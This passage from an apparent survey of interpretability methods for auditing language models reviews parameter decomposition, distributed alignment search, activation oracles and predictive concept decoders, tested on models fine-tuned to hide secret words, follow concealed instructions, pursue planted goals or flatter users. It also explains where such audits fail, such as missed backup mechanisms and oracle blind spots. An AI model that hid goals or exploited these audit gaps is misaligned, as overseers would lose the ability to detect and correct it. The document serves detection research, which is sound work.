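VPD's developers said in a post read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) that the approach was "more-or-less ready" to apply at scale to models people care about. A later test casts doubt on that. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. In the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20, the pieces VPD produced scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Ignoring small importance values didn't help much on the larger models.

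Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output and ties each piece to an SAE-like feature. They argue that VPD's training signal is less useful in deep models because it has to pass back through every later layer. Adding their local reconstruction term to VPD raised its scores slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and VPD needs careful tuning. They also ran it on a single matrix, though it is meant for a whole model. In another of their tests, edits based on VPD pieces were usually no more precise than random edits. But that test measured changes in SAE features at the matrix's own output, which suits a method trained to reproduce that output, so it doesn't show which method would be better for controlling the model's behaviour.

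The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that VPD's predictor has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the subject model. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the subject model. Targeted decomposition requires less: Vigouroux and Sharkey used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition to extract the pieces that the same four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages.

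No one has tested VPD or its variants on detecting deception or finding a hidden goal, and a four-layer model that mostly predicts web text and code is poorly suited to such a test. The work so far shows that some small models have parts that researchers can isolate and edit, which is much less than an audit would require.

VPD's pieces sum to the model's weights, so they can't discard a mechanism as an SAE can. But, as with output-preserving SAEs, the loss doesn't reward VPD for isolating a mechanism whose trigger is missing from the training text, which could matter in an audit.

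The other weakness is that the decomposition can miss backup mechanisms. If two parts of a model do the same job, either one is enough to preserve the output, so the penalty on needed pieces favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned the same copying task twice, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicates. They also found early signs of the problem in the CSS decomposition. A developer who removed every piece linked to a dangerous behaviour might therefore leave a working copy behind.

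Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In an auditing game, that change should contain whatever implements the planted goal, and an auditor would have much less to search. They haven't tried this, and it would require the weights from before the fine-tuning.

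## Finding a chosen variable by swapping it between inputs

Parameter decomposition looks for all of a model's mechanisms at once. A researcher who suspects that a model computes a particular quantity can instead search for that quantity alone, using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS looks for a few directions whose values, when swapped between two inputs, change the model's answer in a way the researcher can predict.

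### Predicting the result of a swap

DAS is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents as a guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the model. The algorithm is an abstraction of the model if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part.

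Suppose a model adds three numbers X, Y and Z, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = X + Y and then adds Z. The base input is 1, 2, 3, so S is 3 and the answer is 6. The source input is 4, 5, 6, so S is 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input with S set to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the model on the base input and replaces the part of the activation thought to carry S with its value from the source run. The causal abstraction literature calls this swap an interchange intervention.

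The table shows what the model would answer if the swapped part actually carried something else. The last column uses a different source.

| What the swapped part carries | Source 4, 5, 6 | Source 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 14 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 17 |
| X + Z | 12 | 15 |
| X alone | 9 | 9 |
| Y alone | 9 | 11 |
| Z alone | 9 | 12 |
| The whole total | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

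With the first source, an answer of 12 matches the prediction but is weak evidence. Each number in that source is 3 higher than in the base input, so swapping in any two of them gives 12. With the second source, the answer depends on which two numbers are swapped in. This is why researchers need many varied pairs of base and source inputs.

But no source can distinguish S from X and Y stored side by side, because swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the paper that introduced DAS. They studied a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, using sentences that differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implied the second,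 and every swap gave the predicted answer. But a second search inside those directions split them almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model was storing the words there rather than the relation between them. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, the same check failed to split the variable for whether two objects were equal, so that network did seem to represent the relation itself.

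### How DAS learns the directions

Since single entries of an activation rarely stand for one thing, DAS learns a matrix P, whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. If b is the activation on the base input and s the activation on the source, the swap produces

h = b + PPᵀ(s − b)

The product PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the k directions. This is equivalent to rotating both activations, exchanging k entries and rotating back, which is how Geiger and colleagues describe it. The model continues from h, and the loss for that pair is the cross-entropy

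loss = −ln p(predicted answer)

In the example, p is the probability the model gives to 12. Gradient descent adjusts the directions to lower the average loss over many pairs, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

The swap has to change the answer, so DAS can't succeed by finding a direction that merely correlates with S, as a probe can. Unlike reconstruction training, DAS doesn't favour directions along which activations are large.

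In DAS, the researcher has to choose the layer, the token and the number of directions. Boundless DAS learns the number of directions by training a mask that controls how much of each rotated entry comes from the source. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca. Researchers usually still choose the layer and token by trial and error.

### Partial success in GPT-2

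In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number experiment on GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning it to add numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4, DAS could swap X, Y or Z separately. By layer 11, it could swap only the total. In between, swapping X + Y worked better than swapping either of the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z when it processes Y. But even swapping X + Y worked for only some pairs of inputs. Swapping the total worked perfectly at every layer, but this reveals almost nothing, because an algorithm whose only variable is its final answer fits any model that answers correctly.

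An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm could be right for 70% of inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore assigned different algorithms to different inputs and assigned the rest to the trivial one. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, one such combination covered 88% of inputs with perfect IIA, while each algorithm it combined covered less than half. Part of that gain comes from the method itself, because the researchers used the swap results to decide which inputs each algorithm should cover.

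In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this by training a classifier to predict which new inputs an explanation will hold for. They tested the idea that Gemma-2-2B finds a fact in a list of ten by tracking its position. Swaps worked well among facts at the start and end of the list but poorly in the middle. A classifier using SAE features selected new inputs on which 98% of swaps succeeded.

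Their method can also suggest missing variables. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. DAS found an early location where swapping the answer worked 78% of the time. The successes came mainly from inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. This pointed to "A and B" as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable pointed to A.

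### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared DAS with other ways of finding a chosen variable. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model on every task. For most tasks, they looked for the variable at each layer and at a few hand-picked tokens.

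A trained mask selected which neurons (single entries of the activation) or SAE features to swap. These methods therefore used the same predicted answers as DAS, but only DAS could learn new directions. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
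| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the right answer, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

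DAS had the highest average score across layers for every variable and model except the carrying variable in Gemma-2, where neurons scored 33, SAE features 32 and DAS 31. SAE features generally scored lower than neurons. The benchmark used public SAEs trained on reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether SAEs trained to preserve the model's output would do better.

Swapping the whole activation scored 100% for the answer's letter at the best layer, probably because the last token's activation carries little else by then. For the city variables, half of the tests use a question about a different attribute from the one being swapped, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, which makes 58% for a city's country a weak result.

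Li and colleagues studied a city's language more closely in the same Llama model, using a version of DAS trained to change the language and leave other attributes alone. Only 14.3% of swaps on held-out data succeeded. About 98% succeeded within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, but swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so those successes are weak evidence that the method can change the language.

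### Swaps that act through a dormant pathway

A swap can produce the predicted answer through a part of the model that normally has no effect. Suppose the first of two numbers in an activation is −10 for the Colosseum and +10 for the Eiffel Tower, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always zero, but changing it would affect later layers. Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt changes only the first number, so the answer stays "Rome".

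Now suppose DAS tries the direction halfway between the two axes. The difference between the activations is (20, 0), and its part along that direction is (10, 10). The swap raises the second number from 0 to 10, and the model answers "Paris". DAS would accept this direction because its loss depends only on the answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. They showed how it can occur alongside a real mechanism, using a network with three hidden neurons. One tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, another would affect the output but is dormant, and the third both tracks the input and affects the output. Patching along the sum of the first two directions has the same effect as patching the third neuron. They suggest removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore and patching again. If the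 effect remains, the direction is probably genuine. In the two-number case the effect would disappear, because the second number is the same on both prompts.

Developers of DAS, including Wu and Geiger, disputed this interpretation in 2024. One of their arguments, as summarised in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), is that an explanation found by DAS is still useful if it lets researchers predict and manipulate the model. That is a good answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but less satisfactory for an auditor, who needs to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

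Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often learned directions have a larger effect than the model itself would produce. They compared each direction's effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the two-number case, the halfway direction adds 10 to the second number, the direction perpendicular to it subtracts 10, and the whole activation changes it by zero.

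DAS was trained with a single direction on up to 90 tasks in 14 models. Copying the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the input. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and for a typical task the effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. Cross-entropy encourages this because the loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01, even if the unmodified model would give only 90%.

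Deeper inside six small models, copying only the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie-review task, copying the whole activation at a verb moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict 9% as much as switching the review did, while copying only the DAS direction moved it 86% as much. At 4,300 of the locations, DAS had an effect where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, but most of these DAS effects were small.

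Changing the loss largely fixes the problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of switching the input instead of maximising confidence, its effect just before the output was typically within 3% of that target. They also recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole activation. IIA can hide an excessive effect because it measures only which answer the model prefers, not by how much. Matching the right effect still doesn't identify the right direction, since many directions can have the same effect.

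### Activations the model never produces

Swapping part of an activation can also create a combination that no real input would produce. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates can do this for almost any shape. It also reports that swaps made with Boundless DAS moved a language model's activations away from their normal distribution.

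This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a patch changed an input's class only by switching on a neuron that stayed off for every natural input of either class. The result looked like confirmation, although the network never classifies natural inputs that way. A patch can also seem harmless on the inputs a researcher tests but change the answer on others.

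Their fix adds a penalty to the DAS loss when swapped activations move away from natural ones. In the addition example, the swapped activation should represent S = 9 and Z = 3, so its target would be the average activation on real inputs with those values, such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). In the language model, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without reducing IIA. In an artificial task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between the distributions of swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes left out of training.

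Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. The target also depends on the hypothesis, because it is an average over inputs that the algorithm treats as equivalent. If the model distinguishes 4 + 5 from 2 + 7, the average may not resemble anything the model produces.

### Powerful maps and rival explanations

Mueller and colleagues give two possible explanations for the weak results for carrying. The models may not carry at all, or they may store the variable in a way that no set of directions can isolate. The second possibility is a reason to replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible, nonlinear map.

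Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can perfectly match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, a powerful enough map could read X, Y and Z from the activation, compute S itself, and choose an activation that makes the model answer 12, so the swap would succeed even if the model never computes S.

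Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this problem occurs in practice. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on the "Mary and John" task even in language models with random parameters, which can't do the task. Simpler maps became sufficient as the models trained, so how complex a map is needed may be informative. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Restricting the map to a rotation makes a misleadingly high IIA less likely but doesn't rule it out. Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on random networks that did no better than chance at their task. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because there were more random directions to search. Language models also have high-dimensional activations, so a high IIA is more convincing if the same search fails on an untrained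 copy of the model.

Several explanations can also pass the test when the network has learned its task. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They wrote two algorithms for XOR and checked every way of matching the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

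These networks had only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so the test couldn't rule out much. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of matches. Larger models might therefore have fewer rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask for evidence of that. Li and colleagues concluded that their GPT-2 model computes "(A and B) or C" and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". To rule out the second formula by the stricter standard, a researcher would also have to look for "A or C" and not find it.

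### Testing a suspected goal

The experiments with DAS described here concern arithmetic, logic, language and facts, not planted goals. DAS could also be applied to the fine-tuned model from the section on probes, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The hypothesised variable would be customer type. The base input could be a free user asking which provider to choose, and the source input a business customer asking the same question. If swapping in the source's value for the variable made the model recommend the fictional provider to the free user, the investigator would have evidence of where the model represents the trigger.

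DAS could also help narrow down what the model is responding to, which might actually be the customer's budget or signs that the conversation is commercially valuable. Pairs of inputs in which a small business has little money and a free user has plenty would separate these possibilities, as the source input 4, 7, 9 did for the sums.

A successful swap wouldn't prove that the model has the goal, because cross-entropy training might find a direction that makes almost any model name the provider. The investigator should run the same search on the model from before fine-tuning and compare the result with that of copying the whole activation. The loss also needs a definite predicted answer, such as a provider's name. A goal that shows up only as a bias across a long conversation would be much harder to score.

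As with probes, the larger obstacle is that the investigator must already know roughly what to look for, which here means what triggers the goal and what it makes the model do. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Li and colleagues' method comes closest to providing one, since it can start from the output alone and propose intermediate variables, but it still needs a defined task and a way to tell which answers are correct.

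## Activation oracles: language models trained to answer questions about activations

To use DAS, an investigator has to turn a suspicion into a variable and predict what each swap will do. It would be much easier to ask, in ordinary language, what the model is trying to achieve. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer such questions from another model's activations.

### LatentQA and the pirate example

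The method comes from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), first released in 2024. Pan and colleagues needed activations paired with questions whose answers they already knew. They got the activations by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct an instruction followed by an unrelated request. For example, they told it to imagine being a pirate and then asked what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate".

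The decoder, which answers the questions, started as a copy of the subject model. Each of the 16,732 training examples consisted of the subject model's layer 15 activations, inserted at the bottom of the decoder, followed by a question with a known answer. Training made that answer more probable.

A decoder that receives activations from the words "you are a pirate" can copy the answer from them. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations from the question about the sky. These activations still contain traces of the instruction because of attention.

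In one test, Llama answered everyday requests in the persona of one of 25 scientists. The decoder, given only activations from the user's messages, identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did when given the whole conversation.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic and several other organisations trained decoders on more varied data and called them activation oracles. Suppose someone wants to know whether a film review is positive. The subject model reads the review, and a program saves three of its activations from layer 18. The oracle's prompt is then "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. At layer 1 of the oracle, the program changes the activation at each placeholder:

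h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one from the subject model. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the added vector as long as h. The oracle then processes the placeholder like any other token. Pan and colleagues had replaced h instead of adding to it, but replacement at layer 1 made activations grow 100,000-fold during training. A drawback of the rescaling is that the oracle gets no information about the original activation's length.

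For the open models, the oracle is the subject model with a LoRA adapter. Training adjusts the adapter to lower −ln p, summed over the tokens of the correct answer, on about a million examples:

- 600,000 ask for the text just before or after the supplied activations. Half come from web pages and half from chat conversations.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
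- 64,000 are LatentQA examples.

Predicting surrounding text requires no labels, so researchers can produce as many of these examples as they like. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

### Four auditing tasks

Anthropic and its collaborators tested the oracles on fine-tuned models that concealed information. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before fine-tuning.

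- Secret word: 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a word, such as "moon", but never say it.
- User's gender: versions of the same model answer as if the user were a man or a woman, but deny knowing which.
- Hidden instruction: a version of Llama-3.3-70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.
- Harmful advice: six models have learned to give bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, and an investigator must work out what the fine-tuning taught them.

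The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method (one that inspects the model's internals). It recovered the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best white-box method. It also beat the white-box methods on the user's gender and tied with one of them on harmful advice. Black-box methods, which only send prompts, did better than the oracle on the hidden instruction, so Anthropic counts oracles as best or tied for best on three of the four tasks.

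The harmful-advice test is evidence that oracles can identify the subject of fine-tuning, which is easier than finding a hidden misaligned goal. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A GPT-5 agent then used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The average score was 2 out of 5, which the agent could get by naming the general topic, such as finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but five of the six models were hardly misaligned outside their topic.

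More varied training data generally helped. The full mixture gave the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. Replacing some of the questions with text prediction while keeping the total at 400,000 examples improved most scores, and using all one million examples improved them further. The benefit varied by task, though, and an oracle trained only on LatentQA data already roughly matched the best white-box methods on the three secret-keeping tasks.

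### Rebuilding the input text

Much of what an oracle reports could come from text inversion, in which it recovers the input text from the activations and answers from that text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether decoders provide information that isn't available from the text (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025; ICML 2026). They trained LatentQA decoders and asked them for facts such as a country's currency. The decoder for Llama averaged 64% over six kinds of fact, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that was given the text and no activations.

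Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the text from layer 15's activations and gave the rebuilt text to ordinary Llama. The average was again 64%. This shows that the benchmark can't rule out that the decoder works by inversion, though it doesn't prove that it does. Pan and colleagues had used the same kinds of fact to argue that their decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32 points.

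Oracle training makes inversion more likely because 600,000 of the million examples directly reward recovering or continuing the surrounding text. For example, if a model has just written about modular arithmetic and an investigator asks what the model is unsure of, an oracle that can recover the phrase "modular arithmetic" can give it as a plausible answer even if the activations contain nothing about uncertainty. The classification data poses a similar risk, so Anthropic and its collaborators used a single activation in two-thirds of those examples.

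### Answering from the oracle's own knowledge

An oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may already know the answer without using the activations. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on biographies of invented people. When the people's attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes among people, and to 0% when they made up both the names and the attributes. For the model trained on shuffled attributes, the decoder's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the model had learned.

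They also tried the reverse, training the decoder, but not the subject model, on the made-up people. The decoder answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the decoder couldn't have read any of them from the subject model, which had no information about these people.

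The broader oracles did somewhat better on a version of the shuffled test. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although more varied training data made no clear difference for that model. These oracles evidently recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

Secret words are a cleaner test because the word isn't in the text. Inversion can only produce a wrong answer, and an oracle without activations could be right at most one time in 20. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) found that four oracles named the word 22 to 43% of the time when they answered freely. Taking the most probable of the 20 candidate words instead raised accuracy to 53 to 65%. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as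 "secret" or "password", so the oracles had more information than their answers showed.

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list of candidates. Asking the oracle how confident it is doesn't help either, since the oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time. The auditor must also choose a layer. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model but 6% with those from halfway. Torrielli and colleagues could choose the better layer for three of their oracles because they knew the secret words.

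### Missing information, backtracking and censored topics

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested released oracles on models that hadn't been fine-tuned to hide anything. In one sample, 49% of the answers were too vague to be useful, such as the claim that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Specific answers could be badly wrong. While Qwen3-32B worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

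The researchers designed three of their tests so that inversion couldn't help. One used pairs of problems, such as a swimming pool question that gave either the pool's length and width or only its floor area. The researchers gave the oracle activations from neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked whether the model lacked information. They also inserted phrases from the model's reasoning about the complete problem into its reasoning about the incomplete one, so that the words were the same but the activations differed.

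| Problem | Phrase tested | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

When the phrases were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict on the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases, and it almost never named the missing fact. The activations at such bland phrases may not have contained the fact, in which case no tool could have found it there.

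In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, but it kept giving numbers such as 10 and 12 regardless of the problem. The last test asked whether the model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle's AUROC was 0.60 at best, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe. The probe's score is probably too high, because Jakkli and colleagues measured it on the probe's training data.

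Results on backtracking were more ambiguous. At 2,300 points where the model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10% of the time. The figure fell to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to backtrack but left the tested tokens unchanged. The oracle found the new reason in eight of these cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. Inversion would produce this pattern, although a nearby word can also name the true reason.

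Qwen models have information about politically sensitive events in China but often deny the events or evade questions about them. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information about three such topics. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine trials with activations and in seven of nine without them. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model, so it has the same information, and its training seems to have made it more likely to share it. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that researchers always include a test without activations.

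Oracles did work in some settings. When the researchers weakly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, its text still looked normal, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". The oracle also predicted nearby text in the model's reasoning better than a language model that saw only the tested tokens. When choosing among four possible reasons for backtracking, the oracle was right on 66% of 15 questions, against 47% for the language model, a difference of about three questions.

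The steering result may help explain the success on fine-tuned models. Narrow fine-tuning can add a fairly constant shift to a model's activations, much as steering does. The secret-word and gender models were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat to weaken this shift, but some of it may remain.

### AObench and better training data

In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix how oracles are trained. They thought many LatentQA questions couldn't be answered from the activations supplied, which would teach an oracle to guess or be vague. To replace these questions, they had a language model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the subject model's activations on that text.

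They also predicted text from the subject model's own reasoning instead of web pages, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the injected vector. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of 11 tests on subjects including missing information, backtracking and secret words. One test supplies activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully.

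The average AObench score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single improvement. Hallucinations increased at first, apparently because the answers had become specific enough to be wrong, then fell as the researchers added the other changes. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

Bauer and colleagues also think some of the earlier criticism came from poor measurement. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is close to chance even when the probability they give "Yes" tends to be higher where "Yes" is correct. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain the weak result of Jakkli and colleagues, because they reported an AUROC too. Scores also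 depend on how many activations the oracle is given. On backtracking, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one token's activation and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens.

Repeated sampling can filter out many hallucinations. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases.

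Simpler tools are still strong competitors to the improved oracles. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early experiment, a model trained on the preceding text without activations did about as well as an oracle, though the researchers don't consider this strong evidence. If this result holds up, oracles would add little to monitoring that reads the text, but they could still show which activations contain a piece of information.

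Text prediction remains a common way to train activation oracles. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer. Predicting web text makes up 37.5% of its training, and predicting responses or the next step of reasoning makes up another 25%.

### Blind spots from training on the model under audit

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle works worse when its training activations come from the model under investigation. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the original model and on each version. The table shows how often an oracle recovered the word from models that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on the secret-word task.

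| Oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Inversion may have contributed to the high scores in the first row, because some activations came from hints the model had written. It can't explain the gap between the rows, since all the oracles were tested on the same models. Each oracle's blind spot was also limited to one word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

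The oracle still represented the missing word but had learned not to give it as an answer. A linear probe could identify the word from the oracle's own activations near the end of the network, and removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 made the correct answer more likely again.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found similar blind spots in small models fixated on Italian food or military submarines. They suggest that if a model's activations contain something about Italian food on every training example, the oracle learns to ignore it because no correct answer depends on it. For example, the answer to whether a review is positive is the same with or without this information, so mentioning Italian food would only raise the loss.

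This is a serious problem for audits of hidden goals. Researchers who plant a goal can train the oracle on the original model, but a developer who suspects that a goal emerged gradually during training may have no version of the model without it. Fornasiere and colleagues tested only models that fully expressed the behaviour, so it is still unclear whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model would work on a later one.

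### Correct answers without a causal test

The oracle's loss depends only on whether its answer matches the one in the training data, so it can succeed either by reading a conclusion the subject model has drawn or by drawing the conclusion itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationality could combine those clues and answer "Irish". The answer would be correct, but it would wrongly suggest that the model had inferred the user's nationality.

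The same ambiguity affects safety questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. If the oracle favours "evaluation", the model may hold that belief and be acting on it, or the oracle may have recognised a prompt that looks like a test. The loss can't separate these cases because oracle training doesn't intervene on the subject model.

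Pan and colleagues ran interventions after training. They adjusted Llama to make the decoder more likely to give a chosen answer, such as one describing a love of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the adjusted model recommended the bridge's toll plaza. The decoder was therefore sensitive to at least some changes that affect behaviour. But the experiment added a new preference to the model, and did not show that a goal the decoder reports in an unmodified model causes that model's behaviour.

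## Predictive concept decoders: predicting text and behaviour through a few concepts

An activation oracle doesn't show what its answer is based on, so an investigator can't easily tell whether the answer comes from the activations or is a guess. In a predictive concept decoder, one half of the tool reduces the activations to a short list of concepts and the other half has to answer from that list, so the list provides a record of the answer's basis. Vincent Huang, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the design in *Predictive Concept Decoders* in December 2025, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the subject model.

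### Sixteen concepts per token

The first half, the encoder, takes an activation a from one layer and computes

c = TopK(Wa + b)

v = Ec

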